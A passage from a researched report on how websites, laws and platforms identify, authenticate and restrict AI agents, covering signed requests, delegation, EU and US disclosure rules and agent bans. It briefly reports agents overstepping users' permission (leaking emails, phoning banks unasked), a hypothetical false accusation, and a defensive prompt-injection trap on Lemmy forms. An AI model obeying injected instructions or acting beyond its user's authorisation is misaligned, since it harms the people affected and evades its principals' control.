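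Even a correct IP address may not identify who runs an agent. The address of a rented server may point to the hosting company rather than the researcher who runs an agent there. Scrapers also change addresses. According to Digiday, one account tried to open about a million Financial Times articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 addresses. That is fewer than two articles per address, so the requests were much easier to connect by account than by address.

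### Signed requests

A signed request carries a cryptographic signature that shows which service sent it. The technique comes from HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's core technical standards, published in 2024. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that applies it to bots and agents. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes the basic arrangement, which works in four steps:

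1. **Key published.** The service creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. **Request signed.** The service's software assembles a short text from parts of the request, such as the name of the website and an expiry time. It computes a signature from this text and the private key, and attaches it to the request.
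3. **Signature checked.** The website fetches the public key, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks that the signature fits both. The check fails if somebody has altered a signed part or used a different key.
4. **Policy applied.** The website decides what this sender may do, for example read articles but not open an account.

A website needs only the agent's public key to check a signature, and it can't forge one with that key. This is an advantage over a password, which a dishonest website could reuse elsewhere. Because the signed text includes the website's name, the site also can't use the signature to pose as the agent at a bank. The expiry time limits how long anyone could reuse a stolen signature on the original site.

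But a valid signature shows only that the request was signed with a particular key. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key there and sign spam with it. An agent that has taken instructions from a malicious web page, known as prompt injection, also still sends validly signed requests. Flanagan notes more generally that knowing which software sent a request does little to help a site decide whether to allow it. The site therefore needs some other reason to trust the domain, such as its past behaviour or somebody else's list of approved services.

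A vendor may sign for millions of customers with one key. Lee points out in *The age of agents* that bots no longer take directions only from their owners. To act against one misbehaving agent, a site needs an identifier for that agent, not only for its vendor. Chan and colleagues proposed such identifiers in 2024, but it is hard to say what they should be attached to. One could identify a piece of software or a single running copy of it, and Flanagan reports that an IETF meeting in San Francisco in November 2026 discussed how existing login standards have been imprecise about the difference. When an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, the subagent is another candidate.

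### Where the standard stands

Web Bot Auth is in use, but the IETF's work on it appears to be late. The IETF approved a working group on 23 October 2025, according to its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The group was due to send its technical specifications to the IETF's approving committee by 30 April 2026, and its operational guidance by 31 August. That April, the IETF discussion draft *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026) was still addressing the group's scope and intent. Individual participants submitted more drafts over the summer, including the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) in June. These drafts are proposals that anybody can submit, not decisions. In November Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, was still promising to help refine the protocol.

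ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests with Web Bot Auth by the end of 2025, and payment companies have since built on the protocol. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use it to recognise shopping agents that have registered with a payment network. A signature alone doesn't show whether an agent is trustworthy, so merchants rely on the network to have vetted it.

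### Proof that an agent acts for a particular user

Many services already let a user give a program limited access to an account through OAuth 2.0, the system behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. The user logs in to the service directly and approves a list of permissions. The service gives the app a token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions, and the app sends the token with each request. The app never receives the password, and the user can cancel the token later.

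*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, to AI agents. It also outlines a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise, auditable rules. This would work well for an instruction such as "spend no more than $400 on the flight". An instruction to avoid anything extravagant is harder to convert, because whoever writes the rule has to pick a number that the user never gave.

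Ordinary tokens are usually too broad to show whether a user wanted a particular action. Ash, for example, leaked emails through mail access that its operator had given it. A token would have correctly confirmed that access, and the leak would still have happened.

Governments also cannot yet fully verify an agent's authority. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports an assessment of public services by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank. She rated their ability to authenticate the person who approves an action as strong, their ability to establish on whose behalf an agent acts as partial, and their ability to verify that someone may represent a company as weak. The ability to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was still "to be built".

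Eichholtzer's remedy is a detailed record of each grant of authority, including who gave it, which acts it permits, whether it is still valid and whether the agent may pass it on. A service could keep these records itself, query an official register, or accept a digitally signed document that the agent carries. Finland already runs a register of this kind, where online services can check in real time whether one person may act for another. The register wasn't designed for autonomous programs, but it could in principle record an agent's permissions too.

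### Agents on a user's own machine

Most of these methods assume the agent runs on a company's servers. A vendor can't safely put its private signing key in a program on a customer's laptop, because the customer could extract the key and sign anything with it. An agent that controls the customer's browser also uses the customer's home IP address and existing logins. Search Engine Journal therefore lists requests that Claude Code sends from users' devices as unverified, even though Anthropic publishes its servers' IP addresses.

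Whether a website can verify an agent may depend on where the agent runs. Maynard, in *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, describes dots, a personal agent from OpenAI that signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it works through the customer's computer. OpenAI advises customers whose cloud browser is blocked to have the agent use their connected computer instead, so a site that blocks the agent's signed requests may soon receive unsigned ones. Meta's agent, Muse, does not sign its requests at all. Maynard has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for Akamai, which sells bot management tools to websites, but OpenAI's advice supports his account.

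Someone who runs OpenClaw on a rented server can also create her own keys, publish the public key on her own domain and have the scaffold sign each request. The signatures would be as valid as OpenAI's, but a website operator who didn't know her domain would have no reason to trust the agent. She would also have to keep the private key where the agent couldn't read it.

Loosemore (2026) accepts in *Know Your Agent* that a service may be unable to tell an agent from its customer. He advises services to check the sender and the user's permission when they can, and to limit consequential actions in every case. A service might cap a payment, ask the account holder to confirm an unusual request, and send a receipt with a way to undo the transaction. These limits also work against a hijacked agent or a human thief. They help less on a forum or a code host, where the harmful action is a post and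 there is no account balance to protect.

### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* set out a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation. Cloudflare developed it with Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, a credential meant to show that its holder is a real person. The proposal concerns shared agents, where many people send requests through one service and a website sees only that service.

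Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices that one client is using her to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. Blocking a software agent can lock out far more people. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 users are abusive, a site that blocks the agent also shuts out the other 99,900.

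The framework lets a website ask for more identification as the risk rises.

| Tier | What the website receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Judge the agent as a whole |
| Session | A link between all the requests in one session | Stop that session |
| Account | An identifier that stays the same across sessions | Build trust with a user, or restrict one |
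| Unique | A third party's identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognise a person who returns under a new account |

The plan also calls for websites to build up a reputation for each identifier, so that a loyal customer keeps her good standing when her agent shops for her. Websites would report abusive users to the agent's vendor, which would have to act against them, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Cloudflare intends to require evidence of such controls before it gives an agent or its vendor verified status. Vendors would therefore be responsible for policing their own paying customers, and Cloudflare would judge whether they had done enough.

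Cloudflare's Account Abuse Protection, which is in early access, flags logins and sign-ups made by personal agents and lets the website apply a firewall rule to a hashed user ID. A hash is a one-way calculation that always turns the same account name into the same code. The website can therefore block one user's code without blocking the agent's other users or putting anyone's name in the firewall rule.

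A hash alone gives limited privacy protection, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Two sites that use the same calculation can also compare hashes to find shared customers. Including the site's name s and a secret key k in the calculation, as h(k, s, u), prevents both as long as k stays secret. The method doesn't work on an agent that reads public pages without logging in, because there is no user ID to block. An abusive user can also open a new account unless the site requires the unique tier.

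Both companies sell things that the framework would make more useful. Cloudflare charges websites for managing bots, and World ID could serve as the credential for the top tier. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity argues that AI can fake any signal that originates in the digital world. That argument favours World ID, which people can obtain in person, though he may still be right. By his count, World ID has more than 40 million users, but only about half of them, nearly 20 million, have verified themselves in person. Even perfect proof that a person is behind an agent would not show that the person approved what it did.

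The framework is also at an early stage. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, notes that Cloudflare announced a coalition without naming its members, and Biometric Update found no timelines for the next steps. More importantly for persistent agents, Cloudflare's main argument covers only agents hosted away from the user's device. Its paper discusses local agents such as OpenClaw separately, near the end.

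### Privacy and the problem of small agents

Flanagan worries most that websites will be able to link a person's activities across different parts of their life. Her example is an agent told to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets its user to a job interview without the user's employer finding out. No airline needs all of that information, but if the agent presents the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruiter, they could piece much of it together. An identifier that stays the same everywhere, as in the unique tier, makes this easy unless its designers deliberately prevent it.

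Even an ordinary signature can cause this problem, and it affects small operators most. Millions of users share OpenAI's signature, but a researcher who signs with a key on her own domain shows every website a label that belongs to her alone. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports a similar warning from a company that sells digital credentials, which says that sites can track the user of an agent that shows the same key everywhere. A central list of approved agents has a different weakness, since whoever runs it may see every booking and can charge for each check.

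Several proposals would let a site trust a visitor without learning who the visitor is. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* describes Private Access Control Tokens, which a site would issue to the browser of someone it already knows is a real person. The browser could then give a token to another site, which would learn that a human was involved but not who it was. The makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox are helping to develop the system, though it has no release date. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an individual draft from July, has the same aim for bots. Because such tokens are anonymous, a site can't use them to recognise a user who has caused trouble before.

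Gatekeeping is hard to solve with cryptography. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are a good building block but objects to how Cloudflare decides which ones to trust. A bot's owner has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes bots that become inactive. Agent Community has a competing interest because it does its own standards work, but a traffic minimum does exclude someone whose agent visits a few dozen pages a day. Such an agent probably burdens websites less than the crawlers Cloudflare has approved.

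The sheer number of self-run agents makes their exclusion worse. Cloudflare's directory has passed 800 entries and receives around 50 applications a week. At that pace, Cloudflare would take about 85 years to list the 220,000 OpenClaw installations reported as exposed. A directory can work for large vendors, but self-run agents would need some automatic way to earn trust.

In its draft charter for the working group, the IETF told the group to address effects on the openness of the web, consider the burden on bots and websites, and avoid architectural bottlenecks. Outside critics remain wary of the IETF's direction. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public information as a central benefit of an open internet in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*. Archivists and researchers also rely on this access,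 and they would need approval too if websites accepted only approved signatures.

There is a practical argument for accommodating honest small agents. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous agent named Tenner, with 24 hours to earn money and a rule against pretending to be human. It reported that websites refused it in the same way whether or not it declared itself an agent, so the system rewarded concealment. It said that CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and blocks on data-centre addresses stopped it before it reached any identity checks.

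A reader suspected that a person had written the email as a stunt, and Schneier, a security writer, conceded that this was possible. The complaint about incentives is valid whoever wrote the email. But a website has little reason to reward a label that takes no effort to write, since a spammer can label itself honestly and still send spam. A signature is a better basis for a reward because the sender can build a reputation under it and lose that reputation by misbehaving.

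### Moltbook and tests for telling people from agents

Some websites set traps for agents instead of identifying them. Another self-described agent wrote to Schneier about sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independent discussion sites. It reported that 8 of the 257 sites requiring an application had hidden or added an instruction aimed at machines. The largest of the eight tells bots to ignore the other questions and give the answer to 24 + 24. This defensive use of prompt injection catches only agents that obey whatever they read, and the sender acknowledged that it will stop working as models improve.

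Moltbook, the social network for agents, needs to keep out people instead of agents. The security company 10a Labs studied 228,684 posts that more than 39,500 accounts published there between 28 January and 13 February 2026. *No Agent's Land* reproduces the company's paper with commentary. An agent has to solve a CAPTCHA before posting, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model, then post through the same programming interface that the agents use.

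The company found two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in bursts, with a peak of about 5,000 in one minute, compared with an average of about nine a minute over the whole period. A simple script can send a burst like that without a person or an agent writing the posts. The site's check could not distinguish between people, agents and scripts.

The paper cites an analysis by a researcher named Li, who estimated that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. The figure is hard to interpret without a definition of "influence". A person might type a post herself, tell her agent to write about a certain subject, or only write the SOUL.md file that gives it a personality. Every OpenClaw agent involves a person in that last sense. Timing offers some evidence, since a scaffold that wakes an agent every half hour tends to leave a regular pattern. However, an operator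 can prompt her agent at any moment, and a script can also post on the half hour.

Uncertainty about whether a person or an agent wrote a post matters for anyone who treats Moltbook as a record of what agents do when left alone, since a dramatic post about machine consciousness might be a person's joke. It matters less for security, because an agent that follows instructions in a malicious post does the same damage whoever wrote them. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful, though it warns that its manipulation category probably included too many. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords, made up about 1.5% of the total.

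Signed requests would help Moltbook only a little. They could show that a post came from a known agent service, and they would make it harder to post as somebody else's agent without that agent's key, but the agent's own operator could still dictate the whole post.

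## Rules on disclosing that an agent is an AI and who runs it

A website can check an agent's signature, but a person who opens an email from the agent usually sees only a name, an address and some text. Several laws and platform rules therefore require a disclosure that people can read. These rules often mix up three facts: that the sender is a machine, which system it is, and which person is responsible for it.

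### One email to a stranger

Suppose the researcher's agent, while checking citations, emails a journal editor and wrongly accuses one of the journal's authors of inventing data. The editor has never heard of the researcher, and the agent's free email account doesn't show her name.

| Fact disclosed | Line in the email | What the editor can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a machine | "An AI agent wrote this email." | Treat the accusation with suspicion | Who can correct it |
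| Which system it is | "I run on OpenClaw and Claude." | Complain to the developers | Which of the many agents built this way sent it |
| Who answers for it | The researcher's name and phone number | Call her, demand a retraction or sue | Whether the name is genuine |

An agent that discloses only that it is a machine is honest about what it is, but the editor still has nobody to hold responsible. If he replies, his message goes to the agent, which may apologise and then email his deputy the next day.

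Naming the system helps a little more if the email also includes an identifier for the specific agent, because the model provider could then look up the account. This isn't possible if the model runs on the researcher's own computer, because no provider is involved.

Naming an agent's operator helps only if the name is accurate. A malicious operator could have the agent name an innocent person, who would then receive the complaints. Cryptographic proof of delegation could prevent this, but few people who receive an email would know how to check it. The person an agent acts for may also be unable to stop it. For example, if a shop runs an agent that writes on a customer's behalf, a recipient with a complaint needs to reach the shop.

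### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the broadest binding rule. Article 50(1) of its AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system and offers it, or puts it into service, under their own name. An agent's provider is often the company that built the scaffold rather than the one that supplies the model.

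The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. That year's amendments to the Act gave some companies until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content from systems already on the market. The amendments did not delay the duty to inform people.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply Article 50 to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or buy things, and say that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". This goes further than Article 50(1), which mentions only disclosing that the system is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A company whose agent said in its emails that it was an AI, but not whom it was acting for, would be ignoring the Commission's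 advice but could argue in court that it had obeyed the law.

The Commission accepts, for example, an AI label at the top of an email as disclosure, but not a line in the terms and conditions, hidden metadata, the word "assistant" or a statement that a system "uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will meet people has to build it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. This rule suits persistent agents, since nobody knows in advance whom they will email.

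The exception for obvious cases applies only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but an agent's email to a stranger rarely would, because a well-written email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Human review can also remove the need for a notice. If the researcher properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it herself, the editor is corresponding with her and the article doesn't apply. The Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review doesn't count, so an operator who has an approval screen but never opens it can't avoid the notice.

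Article 50 is hard to apply to agents that people run themselves. Releasing a system under an open-source licence doesn't remove the duty, but the Commission excludes free components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw calls someone else's model, so its developers could argue that it is only a component. The researcher may have no duty either, because Article 50(1) places none on people who merely use a system. A company that modifies an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider, but it is unclear whether someone who writes a SOUL.md file and names the agent has done enough to become one.

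The Commission lists AI bots on social networks as covered by the disclosure duty, but it defines interaction as a two-way exchange, which may exclude blog posts. Article 50(4) also requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The labelling duty falls on whoever uses the system, except in purely personal use. A post like the MJ Rathbun attack could therefore fall outside both duties if the operator ran the agent as a hobby.

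A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone can complain to the national authority, but if the email said only that an AI agent wrote it, the editor's complaint would give the authority little information for identifying who runs the agent.

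### California and other American states

California's bot law has attracted a lot of attention for a statute that covers so little. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California, but only if all of the following are true:

- The person using the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity.
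- The purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message.
- The deception is meant to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

The researcher's email meets none of these conditions. Even if her agent had claimed to be human, it was not selling anything or campaigning, and a careless operator who never thought about disclosure had no intention to mislead. The law's definition of a bot fits agents better. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* describes a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. But anyone who discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability under the section, without having to name themselves.

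A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have closed most of these gaps. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), the bill would have required bots to disclose their identity before interacting with anyone, answer truthfully when asked about it and not present themselves as human. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it that August.

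California passed a narrower law in September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) shows that it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not present a customer service chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). It covers the easiest case, because these customers already know which company they are dealing with.

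Maine and New Jersey have wider rules, but both concern commerce. New Jersey requires disclosure at the start of any bot's interaction about selling or advertising merchandise or real estate, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Maine's law covers trade with consumers more generally. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, it applies to AI chatbots and "any other computer technology" used in such trade, which is broad enough to cover an agent. Neither law would help the editor, because the agent wasn't trying to sell him anything.

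In California, a live person must speak before an automatic telephone dialler plays a recording, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The caller must give the name, address and telephone number of the organisation behind the call, and ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the message. The rule shows that a legislature can require automated callers to say who is responsible. A live introduction would be hard to require for email, but a name and telephone number would fit in a footer.

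### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Representative Laurel Lee of Florida and two colleagues introduced a federal bill, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, and it is not law. The bill defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other internet source, and expressly includes AI agents. A "stealth bot" is one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, for example because its user-agent string is false.

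The bill prohibits using a stealth bot to access a website in a way that is reasonably likely to damage, impair or burden its technical or commercial operation. It also prohibits intentionally disguising a bot as a human user "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". An undisclosed agent that only reads three pages would probably break neither rule, but one that slows down a database might break the first.

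The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could also sue. The bill doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty for the 16,000 requests to the UN's statistics portal would be about $850 million if each request were a separate violation, or $53,000 if they counted as one. The bill gives the FTC no new power to write regulations, so the courts would probably have to decide how to count them.

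The bill would not require a bot to name its operator. An accurate user-agent string and a statement of purpose would identify the visiting software and why it was there, but a self-run OpenClaw agent could give both without revealing anything about the researcher. The bill also does little for people who receive emails from agents. Its first prohibition concerns access to websites and online services, though the second is vague enough that a court might apply it to an agent that poses as a person in its messages.

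These gaps are easier to understand given who supports the bill. News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* is part of a campaign by news publishers, who are mainly concerned about crawlers that take their articles. The Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* also emphasises website operators who can't tell who is using their content.

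Two other proposals deal more directly with who is responsible. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and duties like those of a fiduciary, who must act in a client's interest. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, concerns agents that hack other systems. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that both the builders of such agents and the businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability.

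Dickinson Wright also describes one large AI company whose contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A contract like this can settle whether the AI company or the customer ultimately pays, but it doesn't help a victim who can't identify either of them.

### Labels on platforms

Platforms can demand more than the law does. X's automation policy combines a label showing that an account is automated with a link to a human-run account, which gives readers someone to complain to.

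The link to a human-run account may not reveal a legal name, because that account may use a pseudonym. But it is often enough for a small problem. Someone who wants an agent to stop replying to their posts needs to reach a person who will read the complaint, but rarely needs that person's home address. X can also take action against an account, such as suspending it, without proving an intent to deceive.

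The label depends on the operator admitting that the account is automated. It also appears only on X, so if the same agent sends an email, the recipient sees neither the label nor the link.

There is little evidence on whether labels change how people respond to agents. The AI Village's agents disclosed that they were AIs in their thank-you emails, and several recipients were still furious. This suggests that a label doesn't make an unwanted message welcome, but nobody sent the same emails without labels for comparison. The disclosure may even have made people angrier, since a thank-you note from a machine can seem insulting. The Commission worries that people will see so many notices that they stop noticing them, so it wants disclosures to be proportionate, but it gives no measurements of how quickly people start ignoring them.

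### Should every agent be traceable to a person?

The best argument for traceable ownership is that it lets people seek redress. The editor in the example wants a retraction, and the author may want compensation. Both need to find the researcher, which they can't do from a label that identifies only a machine.

Traceability could also deter carelessness. Suppose an operator whose agent makes a false accusation would owe $20,000 in damages if the victim found her. If the chance of being found is 1%, the operator can expect to lose $200 per accusation, which may be less than the value of the time she would spend reviewing the agent's drafts. If the chance is 50%, her expected loss is $10,000, and reviewing them looks sensible. This argument is weaker than the one about redress, because many careless operators don't expect their agents to accuse anyone and so never consider the risk.

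Some people have good reasons to keep their names off an agent's messages. An employee might use an agent to ask a regulator about her company's safety record, and she could lose her job if the message named her. Even an operator who faces no such risk may not want to give her phone number to every stranger her agent contacts.

A system like car number plates would better protect the people who run agents. Each email an agent sends would carry a code, the mail provider or a registry would hold the matching name, and a court could order its release. This also has drawbacks. The list of names would attract thieves and governments, and going to court is far too slow and expensive for someone who has received ten annoying emails. Rules could therefore require both a contact address that a person reads, which need not reveal a name, and an identity that investigators can obtain after serious harm.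 The contact address would deal with most of the everyday problems that persistent agents cause.

Critics also object that disclosure rules affect only people who obey them. This is a serious problem for rules meant to stop fraud, because a scammer won't add an honest disclosure footer to emails. It matters less for accidents, because a careless but not malicious operator would probably leave the footer in place if the scaffold added it by default. The mail server should add the footer, because an agent that can edit its own instructions might remove it.

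Disclosure rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Commission encourages model developers to include ways of identifying AI interactions, but someone with a copy of the model and the scaffold can remove them. An investigator also has no model provider account to look up, and no hosting account if the agent runs on a home computer. The investigator would have to trace the operator through the outside services the agent still uses, such as its email account, domain name or internet connection.

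## Platform bans and other ways to stop an agent

A platform can stop an agent without finding its operator. It can suspend the agent's account as soon as it decides that software is running it. In 2026, many platforms began doing this or refusing to let agents log in at all.

### How a platform recognises an agent

An agent that uses a platform's official interface for programs, its API, is easy to recognise. Every request carries a key that the platform issued to a particular developer and can cancel. An agent that clicks through the ordinary website sends no key, so the platform has to infer from other signals that the user is not a person.

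| Signal | What suggests an agent | People it can wrongly catch | Agents it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Activity every half hour, day and night | Colleagues in several time zones who share an account | Agents that run only in waking hours |
| Network | An address in a data centre | People using a VPN | Agents on a home computer |
| Browser | A browser that claims to be one version but behaves like another | People with unusual or privacy-protecting browsers | Agents that control their owner's browser |
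| CAPTCHA | Failure to solve the puzzle | People with poor eyesight or little patience | Agents that solve it or pass it to their owner |

McGinley-Stempel (2025), in *Detecting AI agent use & abuse*, tried three early agent tools on popular websites, and only YouTube and Reddit consistently blocked them. OpenAI's Operator was the easiest to detect because its traffic always came from a known Microsoft data centre and had the same browser signature. BrowserBase's tool changed its IP address and user-agent string between sessions, but could sometimes be detected because the string named a browser version it wasn't running. Anthropic's tool could access even Reddit when it ran on the user's own machine. These results are old, and McGinley-Stempel's company sells detection software, but the difference between hosted and local agents remains.

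When an agent works through its owner's browser at home, a website receives almost exactly what it would if the owner were browsing herself. The platform can still examine behaviour, such as how fast the account clicks or how the mouse moves, but agent tools can imitate human behaviour in both respects.

Even perfect detection wouldn't show whether the owner asked for what the agent is doing, which is what a bank most needs to know.

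### Mistakes in both directions

Suppose agents run 1% of a platform's 10 million accounts. The platform's detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the accounts that people run. The platform would then suspend 90,000 accounts run by agents and 49,500 run by people, so more than a third of its suspensions would be mistakes. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a company's own monitoring in a few minutes, but a person wrongly suspended from a platform loses an account that may hold years of messages.

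Platforms also block agents they meant to admit. Walmart's human-verification checks have interrupted Meta's shopping agent, Muse, even though the two companies have a partnership. Zillow, a property website, acknowledges that its defences against scrapers sometimes catch agents it permits, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, says that agents set off defences built for scammers and hackers. He expects websites to become more annoying for people as more sites add such checks.

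Agents that go undetected are harder to count than those that are blocked. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, puts the number of attempts by major agents that his firm blocks each week in the "tens and twenties". He thinks the number is low because few people use agents for their finances. He may be right, but the count includes only agents that Schwab detected, and it might miss one that logs in from a customer's laptop with her password.

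### Which platforms ban agents and why

X acted early, citing spam. In February 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced stricter detection and warned that X would probably suspend an account "if a human is not tapping on the screen", along with "all associated accounts", even if the user was only experimenting. Mint reports that Bier told developers to use the official API if they couldn't wait for X to support agents properly. Days earlier, he had predicted that OpenClaw would help spammers make Gmail and phone calls unusable within 90 days, which proved too pessimistic. X had already suspended ElizaOS, an open-source project for building agents, in 2025, and a lawsuit followed.

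The "associated accounts" part of the warning makes a false alarm more harmful. If X linked accounts by home internet address, for example, a whole family could lose their accounts because of one teenager's experiment.

Banks worry mainly about money and passwords. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let in just any outside agent because of the risk to clients and the bank. Later that month, Axios reported that large US banks had found agents inside customers' accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, one of the Axios reporters says the agents were largely following their users' instructions and using passwords the users had supplied. Some went further, for example by phoning a bank to complain without asking the account holder. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer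 accounts* notes that the Axios report doesn't establish any financial losses.

The banks responded with blocks and new contract terms. Morgan Stanley began blocking third-party agents, although it said it hadn't seen any rogue ones. Wells Fargo and Citi now say that customers who let an agent handle their money accept responsibility for its mistakes, according to The Blaze (2026).

On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare changed its default settings, which could affect far more websites than any one company's ban. It now sorts automated visitors into search crawlers, crawlers that collect training data, and agents acting for a user. According to Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, sites new to Cloudflare admit search crawlers by default but block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements. The same defaults apply to existing customers on the free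 plan who had never chosen their own settings. Website owners can change these settings, but many people keep the defaults.

Cloudflare says it wants to let publishers accept the crawlers that help readers find them without having to accept all the others. But an agent that compares prices for its user now has trouble reading many of the pages that contain the comparisons. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* points out that a website has no standard way to ask agents to stay away, so it can only block them.

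By mid-October, users of Muse, Grok, OpenAI's dots and an agent called Instinct were complaining that tasks had stopped working on sites such as Amtrak and Cars.com. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), which retells an investigation by The Verge, reports that Yelp admits only agents covered by a paid licence for its data, and that Delta prevents agents from booking tickets. Delta, however, told TechCrunch that it had no integration for such bookings, and didn't confirm that it was deliberately blocking particular agents. Some of the other failures may have been accidents like Walmart's.

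Other companies want the business. Meta has signed agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. The market may still be small. In a survey by the payments company NMI, cited in ynet's *המרד נגד ה-AI*, only 3% of American adults trusted an agent to complete an online purchase.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's password-protected accounts. She treated the customer's permission and Amazon's as separate requirements, and Perplexity had only the customer's, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction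 Against Perplexity's Comet*.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned her order on 4 August. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, therefore concluded that the user "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law could also have exposed ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping.

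The judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under the federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

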